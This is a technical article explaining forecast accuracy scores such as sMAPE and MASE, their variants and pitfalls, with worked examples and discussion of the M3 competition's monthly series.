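# Scoring Forecasts with sMAPE, MASE and MSIS, and What the M3 Monthly Series Show about Automatic Forecasters

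## The forecasting test and the M3 monthly data

A time series records one quantity at regular intervals, such as a factory's monthly output or a country's quarterly exports. The many methods for forecasting its future values range from one line of arithmetic to neural networks trained on huge collections of series. No method is best on all data, so choosing one requires a way to measure how large each method's errors are.

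Researchers who compare forecasting methods over many series often use one of three scores. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) and the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) apply to point forecasts, which give a single number for each future value. The mean scaled interval score (MSIS) applies to interval forecasts, which give a lower and an upper bound meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. Much of the evidence behind such comparisons comes from the M competitions, public contests that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised since the early 1980s. The third competition, M3, included 1,428 monthly series that researchers still use regularly. For example, Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023) tested a new family of statistical models on them in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models*.

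### Hiding the end of the series

A fair test of a forecasting method needs values that the method has not seen, so the tester splits the series in two. The method receives only the earlier part, called the history, and forecasts the later part, called the test period. The tester then compares the forecasts with the actual values. A forecast's horizon is how many periods ahead it is made, so the forecast for the third month of the test period has a horizon of 3.

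A model with enough adjustable parameters can follow any history closely, noise included, and still forecast badly. For this reason, Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, report errors inside the fitting period separately from errors in the hold-out period. In the first M competition, Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, held back the last 6 values of each yearly series, the last 8 of each quarterly one and the last 18 of each monthly one. Those values were not used to choose a model or estimate its parameters.

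Here is the test on a small scale, with an invented quarterly series. The method sees two years of history and forecasts the third.

| Quarter | History, year 1 | History, year 2 | Actual value, year 3 | Point forecast, year 3 | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 108 | 115 | 112 | 3 |
| 2 | 120 | 126 | 130 | 135 | 5 |
| 3 | 140 | 150 | 165 | 155 | 10 |
| 4 | 110 | 116 | 120 | 126 | 6 |

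Write $Y_t$ for the actual value in period $t$, $F_t$ for the forecast, $n$ for the length of the history and $H$ for the number of periods in the test. The mean absolute error is then

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|Y_{n+h}-F_{n+h}\right| = \frac{3+5+10+6}{4} = 6.$$

The absolute values matter because the signed errors, 3, −5, 10 and −6, average 0.5, which would make a mediocre forecast look nearly perfect.

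Each series in the 1982 contest and in M3 has a single cut, so all its forecasts start from the same date. This takes little work, but it makes the results for each series sensitive to that date. A strike or recession just after the cut can distort all 18 monthly errors, and a calm period can make a poor method look accurate. Testers can instead move the cut forward and forecast again from each new position (a rolling origin), but these two contests relied on having many series.

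Results from the 1982 contest suggest why a forecasting test needs many series. Makridakis and colleagues ran an analysis of variance on the errors of 24 methods over 68 monthly series. The F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, was 293 for differences between series, about 12 for differences between horizons and about 10 for differences between methods. The analysis assumes normally distributed errors, which these were not, so the exact figures deserve little trust. Still, the errors depended far more on the series than on the method, so a ranking of methods based on a handful of series mostly reflects which series were chosen.

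### Naive forecasts

An MAE of 6 means little without comparison to the MAE of a benchmark, usually a forecast that involves almost no modelling.

The naive forecast repeats the last observed value at every horizon, so $F_{n+h} = Y_n$. In the example, all four forecasts are 116, and the third-quarter forecast misses the peak by 49.

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season one cycle earlier, which here gives 108, 126, 150 and 116. If the test period is longer than one cycle, the forecasts repeat. With monthly data, the forecasts for months 13 to 18 are the same as those for months 1 to 6.

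Naive2, the benchmark of the M competitions, keeps the seasonal pattern but updates the level. It starts by estimating how far each season usually stands above or below the year's general level, using ratios to a moving average. For the third quarter of year 1, the average over a full year centred on that quarter is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100 + 120 + 140 + 110 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 108}{4} = 118.5,$$

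and $140/118.5$ is about 1.18, so third quarters run some 18% above the general level. The same calculation gives roughly 0.91 for the fourth quarter, 0.88 for the first and 1.01 for the second. (With a longer history each index would draw on several years. Eight values allow only one ratio per quarter.) Dividing the last value, 116, by its own index gives a seasonally adjusted level of about 126.8. Naive2 carries that level forward unchanged and multiplies it by the index of each coming quarter.

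| Forecast | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 116 | 116 | 116 | 116 | 17.0 |
| Seasonal naive | 108 | 126 | 150 | 116 | 7.5 |
| Naive2 | 112.0 | 128.6 | 149.8 | 116.0 | 5.9 |
| The example's method | 112 | 135 | 155 | 126 | 6.0 |

Naive2 scores slightly better than the example's method, although it misses the peak by 15 and the method misses it by 10. Four errors on one series are too few to show which is better, but they do show why a benchmark that puts the seasonal pattern back into its forecasts is harder to beat than the plain naive forecast. Any method that accounts for seasonality would beat the plain naive forecast on data like these. A more refined seasonal adjustment may not make Naive2 any harder to beat. Makridakis and colleagues also adjusted their series with the indices of CENSUS II, a more elaborate procedure, and got no better forecasts than with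 the simple ratios.

### Errors in different units

Averaging the MAE over many series works only if they share a unit and are roughly the same size, which is not the case in a mixed collection. The first series of the 1982 contest is the yearly turnover of the French car maker Renault. In the version distributed with Mcomp, a data package for the statistical language R, it starts at 3,600 and passes 1.18 million in the test period. A forecast that is 5% off at 1.18 million misses by about 59,000, while a forecast that is 5% off on a series near 100 misses by 5 and has almost no effect on the average of the two. Dividing the Renault figures by a million would reverse the imbalance without making any forecast better or worse.

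Squaring the errors makes this worse. The root mean squared error (RMSE), long a favourite among academics, is the square root of the average squared error. As Armstrong and Collopy (1992) recount in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Arnold Zellner used it to declare a Bayesian method the most accurate in the first M competition. Chris Chatfield then went back to the data and found that five of the 1,001 series largely determined the RMSE rankings.

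The solution is to divide each error by a quantity in the same unit before averaging, so that the unit cancels. sMAPE divides by the average size of the actual value and the forecast. MASE and MSIS divide by the typical error of a naive or seasonal naive forecast on the series' historical data. The scores differ mainly in the divisor, which also causes many of their faults.

### The M3 competition

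*The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) reports the results of a forecasting contest on 3,003 series. According to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page, the organisers meant to replicate and extend the two earlier contests with more series and more participants, especially neural network researchers. Entrants forecast each series from its history without seeing the test values. The published comparison covers 24 methods.

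| Interval | Series | Shortest history | Longest horizon | Forecasts per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 645 | 14 | 6 | 3,870 |
| Quarterly | 756 | 16 | 8 | 6,048 |
| Monthly | 1,428 | 48 | 18 | 25,704 |
| Other | 174 | 60 | 8 | 1,392 |

The monthly series make up a little under half of the M3 collection but 69% of the individual forecasts, because they have a long test period. A simple average over every forecast in M3 therefore mostly reflects accuracy on the monthly data.

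Methods that run without supervision are more practical for this many series. In the 1982 contest, the Box–Jenkins methodology, in which an analyst studies plots and correlations of each series before choosing a model, took more than an hour per series on average. At an hour per series, the M3 monthly set would occupy one person for about 36 forty-hour weeks. Most of the other methods were what Makridakis and colleagues called completely automatic. The program made any choice of model, estimated the parameters and produced the forecasts, and nobody adjusted them afterwards. Anyone with the program and the data can therefore reproduce the forecasts exactly.

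An automatic forecaster, in this sense, can still rely on plenty of human judgement, as long as people exercise it once for the whole collection and not series by series. The Carbone–Longini filter, one of the 1982 entries, qualifies. Its developers fixed the starting values and the damping factor in advance, the same for every series. The program then chose by rule how many past values to use and whether to difference the data (replace values by their changes), and it processed all 1,001 series in a single run of about three hours of computer time. The Bayesian entry does not quite qualify, because although it ran mechanically once started, someone first spent about five minutes on each series deciding on the model.

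### The monthly series

The International Institute of Forecasters, which hosts the data, sorts the 1,428 monthly series by subject. There are 474 micro (from individual firms or parts of firms), 334 industry, 312 macro (national aggregates), 145 finance, 111 demographic and 52 other series. The set is tiny by present standards. *M3 Monthly Dataset* (2020), a copy that researchers at Monash University and the University of Sydney put online, is a compressed file of 336 kilobytes.

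The histories run from 48 to 126 months. The shortest contain very little data for learning a seasonal pattern, because each calendar month appears only four times. A centred moving average also loses six months at each end, which leaves three ratios for estimating each Naive2 index. The 18-month forecast period is more than a third as long as these shortest histories.

All the values are positive. Percentage errors become unreliable at or near zero, so they work better on M3 than they would on much real data. Mcomp's documentation notes that the 1982 series were also all positive and calls this unrepresentative. It is not certain that every value in M3 as a whole is positive, because forvis' *Accuracy evaluation*, a guide to checking forecasts in R, reports a few zeros among the yearly series. It does not report any in the monthly set.

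Because their values are positive, the M3 monthly series also include almost no intermittent series, in which stretches of zeros alternate with occasional sales. Sales of spare parts follow this pattern, as do the monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers, one of Hyndman and Koehler's examples. A method's accuracy on the M3 monthly series is therefore hardly any guide to how well it would forecast sales of slow-moving stock.

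Most of the series are also fairly smooth compared with data such as website traffic, though rather jumpy compared with a country's yearly output. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues, 2026) describes the M-competition data as regular, short and low in noise compared with GiftEval, a newer and more varied benchmark. However, Makridakis and colleagues found in 1982 that randomness played a much larger part in monthly and firm-level data than in quarterly or yearly national figures, and a third of the M3 monthly series are firm-level.

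In *Exploring time series collections used for forecast evaluation*, Hyndman, Kang and Smith-Miles (2016) ask whether the field's reliance on M3 favours methods that happen to suit series from its domains and of its lengths and frequencies. Another problem is that the test values, which were hidden from the original entrants, have been public for more than two decades, so anyone developing a method today can check it against them as often as they like. The risk is more direct for a neural network trained on a large collection of outside series, because that collection may include the M3 data. Oreshkin and colleagues count this kind of overlap among the main threats to honest testing, and trained their own networks only on simulated series to rule it out.

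## Scoring point forecasts with the symmetric percentage error (sMAPE)

To score a single forecast, sMAPE divides the absolute error by the average size of the actual value and the forecast. The score for a series is the mean of these ratios over the test period, in percent:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{200\,\left|Y_{n+h}-F_{n+h}\right|}{\left|Y_{n+h}\right|+\left|F_{n+h}\right|}$$

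The factor of 200 is 100, to convert to a percentage, times 2, because the average of two numbers is half their sum. In the first quarter of the worked example, the error is 3 and the average of 115 and 112 is 113.5, so the sMAPE term is 3 / 113.5, or 2.64%. The table compares the sMAPE terms with ordinary percentage errors, which divide by the actual value alone. The mean of the ordinary percentage errors is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE).

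| Quarter | Actual | Forecast | Absolute error | Ordinary percentage error | sMAPE term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 112 | 3 | 2.61% | 2.64% |
| 2 | 130 | 135 | 5 | 3.85% | 3.77% |
| 3 | 165 | 155 | 10 | 6.06% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 120 | 126 | 6 | 5.00% | 4.88% |
| Mean | | | 6 | 4.38% | 4.39% |

The two means are almost equal because the differences between the columns cancel. The sMAPE term is the larger of the two when the forecast is too low (quarters 1 and 3) and the smaller when it is too high. On the same test values, Naive2 has an sMAPE of 4.2%, the seasonal naive forecast 5.6% and the naive forecast 12.6%, so the four methods rank in the same order as on mean absolute error.

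### Origins and variants

MAPE was the main score of the first M competition. Its best-known weakness is that it favours low forecasts. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi, in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, quote the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong's 1985 explanation: "a forecast of 0 can never be off by more than 100%", whereas errors on the high side have no limit. This holds for positive data and non-negative forecasts. Tofallis found, in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, that the bias also affects the choice between methods, because MAPE systematically selects those whose predictions are too low.

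Armstrong's remedy was an "adjusted MAPE" that adds the forecast to the denominator. In *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, Rob Hyndman found that several later authors changed the formula slightly, often without citing Armstrong. The versions differ in where they take absolute values and in whether they halve the result. The last two columns of the table apply each version to a single forecast.

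| Version | Term, in percent | Actual 100, forecast 150 | Actual 10, forecast −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (1985); M3 paper (2000) | $200\lvert Y-F\rvert/(Y+F)$ | 40 | −600 |
| Flores (1986) | $100\lvert Y-F\rvert/(Y+F)$ | 20 | −300 |
| Makridakis (1993) | $200\lvert Y-F\rvert/\lvert Y+F\rvert$ | 40 | 600 |
| Chen and Yang (2004) | $200\lvert Y-F\rvert/(\lvert Y\rvert+\lvert F\rvert)$ | 40 | 200 |

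A score of −600% lowers the method's average and so makes a terrible forecast look excellent. Armstrong's measure has no limit in either direction, because the sum of the actual value and the forecast can come arbitrarily close to zero from either side. Armstrong believed it ran from 0 to 200, and the M3 paper gave the range as −200 to 200. Only the last version stays between 0 and 200 for all data. (Chen and Yang themselves left out the factor of 100, so their scale runs from 0 to 2.) Hyndman considers this version the most sensible definition and suspects that it is what Armstrong and Makridakis had in mind. Smyl and colleagues also use it.

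If the actual values and forecasts are all positive, the versions agree apart from Flores's factor of one half. The M3 data are all positive, but a few of the entrants' forecasts are not. Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 scores exactly with any of the definitions.

The halved version causes more trouble in practice because it is also called sMAPE and its range of 0 to 100 looks natural for a percentage. The worked example scores 2.19% on it. Software packages also differ. The documentation page *SMAPE* for permetrics, a Python library of accuracy measures, describes four variants, and the sMAPE in climpred, a package for checking climate predictions, has a maximum of 1. Good methods score around 14% on the M3 monthly series with the usual formula, so a reported score near 7% more likely reflects the halved version than a much better method.

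### Two meanings of symmetry

sMAPE is called symmetric because its formula treats the actual value and the forecast alike, so swapping them doesn't change the score. Makridakis objected in 1993 that MAPE gives 33% for an actual value of 150 and a forecast of 100, but 50% for an actual value of 100 and a forecast of 150, although the forecast is off by 50 both times. sMAPE gives 40% in both cases.

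However, a forecaster usually compares forecasts that are too high or too low against the same actual value.

| Actual | Forecast | Ordinary percentage error | sMAPE term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 110 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 100 | 150 | 50% | 40.0% |
| 100 | 200 | 100% | 66.7% |

When the actual value is 100, forecasts of 50 and 150 have the same ordinary percentage error, but the sMAPE of the lower forecast is two-thirds larger. Goodwin and Lawton pointed this out in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (1999), where they called the measure "far from symmetric", particularly for large errors. They also showed that sMAPE can fall as the absolute error grows. With the same actual value and only positive numbers, a forecast of 160 misses by 60 and scores 46%, while a forecast of 50 misses by 50 and scores 67%. With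 the 1993 formula, this can happen even between two forecasts that are both too low, since −50 scores 600% and −300 scores 400%.

The direction of these effects is easy to get backwards. Hyndman admits that he and Anne Koehler did so in their 2006 paper, where they wrote that MAPE penalises positive errors more heavily. He thinks they were thinking of a forecast that is too high as a positive error. That error is negative under the usual definition, which is actual minus forecast.

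Chen and colleagues give the most charitable explanation of why sMAPE is called symmetric. A forecast of a positive quantity can fall only as far as zero but can rise without limit, and sMAPE assigns the same worst score, 200%, to both extremes. It is symmetric in proportions, so a forecast of double the actual value scores the same as a forecast of half. Whether that is desirable depends on the use. If a shop loses about as much by ordering 50 units too many as by ordering 50 too few, sMAPE is a poor guide because it scores those two errors so differently. For a quantity that grows by multiplication, such as the number of users of a new service, it may be more natural to compare proportional errors.

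### The score as a function of the ratio

For positive values this proportional symmetry has an exact form. Let $u = \ln(F/Y)$, the natural logarithm of the ratio of forecast to actual value. Dividing the top and bottom of the sMAPE term by $\sqrt{YF}$ gives

$$\frac{200\,|Y-F|}{Y+F} = 200\,\frac{\left|e^{u/2}-e^{-u/2}\right|}{e^{u/2}+e^{-u/2}} = 200\tanh\!\left(\frac{|u|}{2}\right).$$

The score therefore depends only on the ratio. Swapping the two numbers changes the sign of $u$, but the absolute value removes the sign, so the score stays the same. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is nearly linear near zero and then flattens towards 1, so the term is roughly $100|u|$ for small errors and levels off just below 200 for very large ones.

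| Forecast too high or too low by a factor of | $100\lvert u\rvert$ | sMAPE term |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | 40.5 | 40.0% |
| 2 | 69.3 | 66.7% |
| 10 | 230.3 | 163.6% |
| 100 | 460.5 | 196.0% |

When the forecast and the actual value differ by a factor of up to about 1.5, sMAPE is nearly equal to the absolute difference between their logarithms. Tofallis proposed the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to actual value as an alternative to MAPE, and found in simulations that it was far better at selecting models when the scatter in the data grows with their level. For large errors, the size of this logarithm keeps growing while sMAPE barely increases.

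Because of this flattening, one wild forecast cannot dominate the average, an advantage that Chen and colleagues stress. In an 18-month test period, a single month can add at most 200/18, or about 11 percentage points, to the score of a series. Under MAPE, one month with a very small actual value can add thousands. But sMAPE barely distinguishes a bad forecast from a far worse one. Going from ten times too high to a hundred times too high adds only 32 points to that month's error.

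### The forecast with the lowest expected score

Even when a forecaster knows the probability of every possible outcome, the best single number to forecast depends on the score. The mean of the outcomes minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. The forecast that minimises the expected MAPE is what *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* calls the (−1)-median, which is the median after dividing each outcome's probability by its value. This division gives small outcomes more weight, so MAPE favours low forecasts.

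A forecaster who wants a good sMAPE on a fairly steady series should aim near the median. When all the plausible outcomes are close together in proportion, the expected score is nearly the expected absolute difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. The median of the logarithms minimises that difference, and it equals the logarithm of the ordinary median because taking logarithms does not change the order of the outcomes. Smyl and colleagues in effect forecast the median by simulating thousands of possible futures for each series and using the 50th percentile as the point forecast.

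Even the rolls of a die vary enough for the scores to disagree about the best forecast. Stephan Kolassa and Roland Martin used dice to compare several percentage errors in an article summarised on the blog of the statistical software company SAS (2011). A fair die has an average of 3.5, and every number from 3 to 4 is a median. The expected absolute error is the same for any forecast in that range. MAPE is lowest for a forecast of 2, at 51.7%, and sMAPE is lowest for a forecast of 4, at 46.2%. sMAPE favours a slightly high forecast because a roll of 1 is proportionally so far below any sensible forecast that raising the forecast a little adds little to the error on that roll.

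With a much wider spread, the median can become a bad choice. Take a quantity that will be 10 with probability 0.40, 100 with probability 0.15 and 1,000 with probability 0.45. The median is 100. Forecasting 100 gives a perfect score 15% of the time and 163.6% otherwise, so the expected sMAPE is 0.85 × 163.6, or about 139%. Forecasting 1,000 gives

$$0.40 \times 196.0 + 0.15 \times 163.6 + 0.45 \times 0 \approx 103\%.$$

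| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected ordinary percentage error | Expected sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 459 | 58% | 113% |
| 100 (median) | 441 | 401% | 139% |
| 469 (mean) | 478 | 1,915% | 129% |
| 1,000 | 531 | 4,095% | 103% |

Each of the three scores is lowest for a different forecast. The median, which is best on absolute error, has the highest sMAPE of the four forecasts. An error by a factor of a hundred raises sMAPE only a little more than an error by a factor of ten, so a forecaster can get a lower sMAPE on average by predicting the most likely outcome and ignoring how far away the others are.

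No forecast between the listed outcomes can do better than 103% either. Plotted against the logarithm of the forecast, each outcome's contribution to the expected score bends downwards on each side of that outcome. The total therefore also bends downwards between two neighbouring outcomes, so its lowest point in that range is at one end. Kolassa (2026) reports in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* that, for count data such as units sold, the best forecast under sMAPE is always a whole number. The same reasoning explains this result. If a shop sells 2 units on some days and 3 on others, a method chosen on sMAPE will not tell it its average sales.

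Few monthly series have possible future values that span a factor of a hundred. Errors on the M3 monthly series are typically around 14%, and at that size the straight-line approximation is almost exact and the median is close to the best forecast. The flattening matters for the minority of series on which methods fail badly, because it reduces sMAPE's penalty for large errors.

### Zeros and the choice of origin

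The ordinary percentage error is undefined when the actual value is zero. sMAPE is still defined as long as the forecast is not also zero, which is one reason people use it for slow-moving stock. But when $Y = 0$, the error and the denominator both equal $|F|$, so the term is 200% for any nonzero forecast. A forecast of 0.1 units scores as badly as a forecast of 5,000. If the forecast is also zero, the term is 0/0, and the tester has to decide whether to count it as a perfect score or leave it out.

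Kolassa shows that when a series contains enough zeros, the forecast with the best expected sMAPE is zero. The absolute error also favours a zero forecast once more than half of the values are zero, but sMAPE can do so with fewer zeros. For example, a spare part might have no sales in 40% of months, and sales of 1, 10 or 100 units in 20% of months each. If a correct zero counts as a perfect score, always forecasting zero has an expected sMAPE of 0.60 × 200, or 120%. The best positive forecast, 10 units, has an expected sMAPE of about 145%. Following the best-scoring forecast would therefore mean holding no stock of a part that sells in most months and averages 22 units a month.

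Negative actual values cause a similar failure. Whenever the actual value and the forecast have opposite signs, the term is exactly 200%, even if the two numbers are −0.01 and 0.01. The score is therefore unsuitable for data such as monthly share returns, which hover around zero.

sMAPE requires a scale with a meaningful zero, even when all the values are well above zero. Armstrong and Collopy made the same point about MAPE in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*. If the actual temperature is 20°C and the forecast is 22°C, the sMAPE term is 9.5%. The same temperatures give 5.2% in Fahrenheit (68 and 71.6) and 0.7% in kelvins.

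Adding 1,000 to every number in the worked example has the same effect. The mean absolute error is still 6, but sMAPE drops from 4.39% to 0.53%. A series can therefore look easy to forecast merely because its values are large compared with how much they vary. Comparing two methods on the same series is safer, since both get the same advantage. But in an average over many series, those with large proportional swings count for more.

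### The case for using it on M3

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler rejected sMAPE and every other measure used in the first and third M competitions. They objected mainly that these measures become infinite, undefined or misleading on ordinary data, and that sMAPE can be negative even though it is called an "absolute" error. Their examples included monthly returns on Disney shares, which contain zeros and negative values. They proposed replacing these measures with MASE.

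These objections are strong against sMAPE as a general-purpose score but weaker for the M3 monthly series. The monthly values are all positive, and the version with absolute values in the denominator cannot be negative. sMAPE still treats high and low forecasts unevenly, and it still depends on how far a series is above zero.

Smyl and colleagues accept that sMAPE has well-documented problems but argue that it may still be the fairest score for comparing a new method with the original M3 entrants. It was the competition's primary measure, so the entrants would have optimised their methods for it and not for MASE, which was applied to them years later.

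How much this matters depends on how far the entrants tuned for sMAPE, which Smyl and colleagues assume but do not test. The competition also used other measures, including medians of relative errors and rankings. Many statistical methods estimate their parameters by maximum likelihood, as exponential smoothing models usually do, so any tuning for sMAPE would have come mostly through the choice of model or later adjustments. The argument is stronger for entrants who chose between methods by comparing their sMAPE on held-back data.

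Hyndman sees little point in using sMAPE except for easy comparison with the published M3 results, and notes that even this does not require it. The Mcomp package includes the entrants' forecasts, so anyone can rescore them with another measure. Rescoring is convenient, but it does not resolve the concern about fairness, because the entrants made their forecasts with the competition's scores in mind.

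Smyl (2025), in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE*, has since proposed a modified formula for non-negative data, meant to handle both large values and series full of zeros. It appeared in Foresight, a journal for forecasting practitioners, with a commentary in which Kolassa called for simulations to test how any error measure behaves in different situations. Kolassa's 2026 paper concludes that sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that nobody should use it. The worked example fits "unnecessary", since its sMAPE of 4.39% is almost the same as its MAPE of 4.38%, and the spare part fits "dangerous". For work on M3, the remaining reason to report sMAPE is the one Smyl and colleagues give, and they report MASE beside it.

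## Scoring point forecasts with the scaled error (MASE)

MASE compares a method's errors in the test period with the errors that a very simple forecast makes within the history. The average size of those simple errors is the scale, $Q$, and MASE divides the mean absolute error by it:

$$Q = \frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}\left|Y_t-Y_{t-m}\right|, \qquad \text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{Q}$$

Here $m$ is the number of periods between a value and the earlier value used as its forecast. The simple forecast is the seasonal naive forecast when $m = 12$ for monthly data or $m = 4$ for quarterly data, and the one-step-ahead naive forecast when $m = 1$.

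In the worked example, the four quarters of year 2 differ from those of year 1 by 8, 6, 10 and 6, so the seasonal scale is their mean, 7.5. The method's mean absolute error in year 3 is 6, so its MASE is 6 / 7.5 = 0.80, which means its errors were on average 80% as large as the changes from year 1 to year 2.

MASE depends only on differences between values, so it avoids several of sMAPE's faults. Adding 1,000 to every number in the example leaves the score at 0.80, and temperature forecasts get the same score in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 50 and 150 get the same score.

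Dividing by the mean of the history would be a simpler way to remove the unit. The mean is 121.25 in the example, so the score would be 4.9%. As R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) explains, this works when the level is stable but not when the series has a trend, because the mean changes as new data arrive. If a quarterly series rises by 2 every quarter, its seasonal scale stays at 8, but its mean keeps growing, so the same error gets a lower score each year.

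### Two scales in print

Hyndman and Koehler used one-step differences when they proposed MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, and they scored the M3 data with them. In the worked example, these differences are 20, 20, 30, 2, 18, 24 and 34. Scaling by their mean, 21.14, lowers the method's MASE from 0.80 to 0.28.

The M4 competition, which followed M3 and covered 100,000 series, used the seasonal scale, as do most later recalculations on M3. Häußer (2026), in *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, also uses it and considers it more appropriate for seasonal series. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, use both scales. Their simulated data come from nine processes, with $m = 12$ for the two seasonal ones and $m = 1$ for the rest.

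| Forecast | MAE | MASE, seasonal scale | MASE, one-step scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 17.0 | 2.27 | 0.80 |
| Seasonal naive | 7.5 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Naive2 | 5.9 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| The example's method | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

A reported MASE of 0.80 could therefore come from the example's method or from the plain naive forecast, whose errors are almost three times as large. No fixed factor converts one version of MASE into the other. The example is strongly seasonal, so its one-step differences are much larger than its seasonal ones. In a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus an unpredictable step, changes over 12 months are about 3.5 times (the square root of 12) as large as changes over one month, so MASE is lower on the seasonal scale.

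The choice of scale can change which method ranks higher in an average over several series, though not on a single series, because it changes how much each series counts in the average. Suppose series A is the worked example and series B is a quarterly random walk with a one-step scale of 5 and a seasonal scale of 10.

| | MAE on series A | MAE on series B | Mean MASE, seasonal scale | Mean MASE, one-step scale |
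|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 6 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Method Q | 9 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Method P has the lower MASE on the seasonal scale, and method Q has the lower MASE on the one-step scale. Before comparing MASE figures from two papers, a reader should check that both used the same $m$.

### What a value of 1 means

A post on Stack Exchange correctly explains that a MASE above 1 implies that the forecast did worse out of sample than the naive forecast did in sample. Many users, and Häußer, instead take a MASE above 1 to mean that the method lost to the benchmark and a MASE below 1 to mean that it won. That interpretation would be correct if the scale came from the test period, but the scale comes from the history.

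The two sets of errors also have different horizons. The errors used to compute the scale are all one step or one season ahead, while the M3 monthly forecasts run to 18 months. On a random walk without drift, the naive forecast is the best available, and its expected error grows with the square root of the horizon. That error is about 4.2 times the one-step error at month 18, and about 2.9 times on average over the 18 months. The best possible forecast therefore has a MASE of about 2.9 on the one-step scale and about 0.85 on the seasonal scale.

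Even the seasonal naive forecast does not generally score 1 on the seasonal scale. Over an 18-month horizon, its last six forecasts use values from two years earlier, as do its last four over an 8-quarter horizon. The table gives its approximate MASE on three idealised kinds of series.

| Series | 18 months | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed seasonal pattern plus independent noise | 1.00 | 1.00 |
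| Random walk | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Steady trend without noise | 1.33 | 1.50 |

Häußer's results show the same thing on real data. The seasonal naive forecast has a mean MASE of 1.195 on 2,400 monthly M4 series, forecast 18 months ahead, and 1.522 on 1,200 quarterly series, forecast 8 quarters ahead. Most of the quarterly series have strong trends, which probably explains much of the gap.

All 13 methods in the quarterly comparison, including the seasonal naive forecast, have a mean MASE above 1. The lowest is 1.097, for ES-RNN, the combination of exponential smoothing and a neural network that won M4. Nine of the other twelve methods beat the seasonal naive forecast, so a mean MASE above 1 does not show that a method lost to it, although it is commonly interpreted that way.

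Testing whether a method beats a benchmark requires scoring both over the same test period. On a single series the scale cancels, so the ratio of the two MASEs equals the ratio of the two mean absolute errors. In the worked example, the seasonal naive forecast's errors in year 3 happen to average 7.5, the same as the scale, so its MASE is exactly 1.00 and the ratio is the method's own MASE, 0.80.

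When Hyndman and Koehler applied MASE to M3, they correctly explained that a value of 2 means the test-period errors are about twice as large as the naive forecast's one-step errors in the historical data.

### The forecast that MASE rewards

The scale is fixed before the method makes its forecast, so the forecast with the lowest expected MASE is the one with the lowest expected absolute error. This is the median of the actual value's probability distribution. Raising a forecast slightly reduces the error by that amount if the actual value turns out higher, and increases it by the same amount if the value turns out lower. Raising it therefore reduces the expected error as long as the actual value is more likely to be above the forecast than below it, which is the case until the forecast reaches the median.

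Many statistical models aim for the mean instead. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, note that fitting a model usually gives forecasts that minimise the squared error. If the distribution is symmetric, the mean and the median are equal. If the model works on logarithms, converting its forecasts back gives the median. In other cases, MASE penalises a method for forecasting the mean of a skewed quantity, even when the user needs the mean. A company that adds up monthly forecasts to get a yearly total usually needs the mean, because the monthly means add up to the mean of the total, which is generally not true of medians.

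### Series with zeros

MASE never divides by an actual value from the test period, so it still works when some of those values are zero. It also works when some consecutive values in the history are equal, as in the M3 series N0472, which Hyndman and Koehler use as an example. The naive forecast's error is zero at those points, so any measure that divides each error by the matching naive error becomes infinite or undefined. MASE avoids this by averaging the naive errors before dividing. It was the only measure in Hyndman and Koehler's comparison that they could use on all three of their example series.

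MASE is undefined only if every difference in the history is zero. For the one-step scale, that requires a constant history. The seasonal scale is also zero if the history repeats the same seasonal pattern exactly.

However, a score that is defined for intermittent data can still reward the wrong forecast. One process that Ebrahim and colleagues simulate has demand in 30% of periods, averaging 5 units when it occurs. Average demand is 1.5 units per period, but the median is zero. Always forecasting zero gives an expected absolute error of 1.5, compared with about 2.1 for always forecasting 1.5, so a method that estimates average demand perfectly scores 40% worse.

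For the earlier example of a spare part that sells 22 units a month on average, a forecast of 1 unit has the lowest expected MASE. This is only slightly better than the forecast of zero, which has the lowest expected sMAPE.

### Small and unstable scales

The scale is estimated from the series' history, so it is less precise when the history is short. Ebrahim and colleagues measured how much it varies between series generated by the same process. For one seasonal process, its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.33 with 24 monthly observations and 0.09 with 200.

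A value of 0.33 is large enough to matter. A scale a third below its average multiplies MASE by 1.5, and a scale a third above multiplies it by 0.75. The same forecast errors can therefore score twice as high on one series as on another from the same process.

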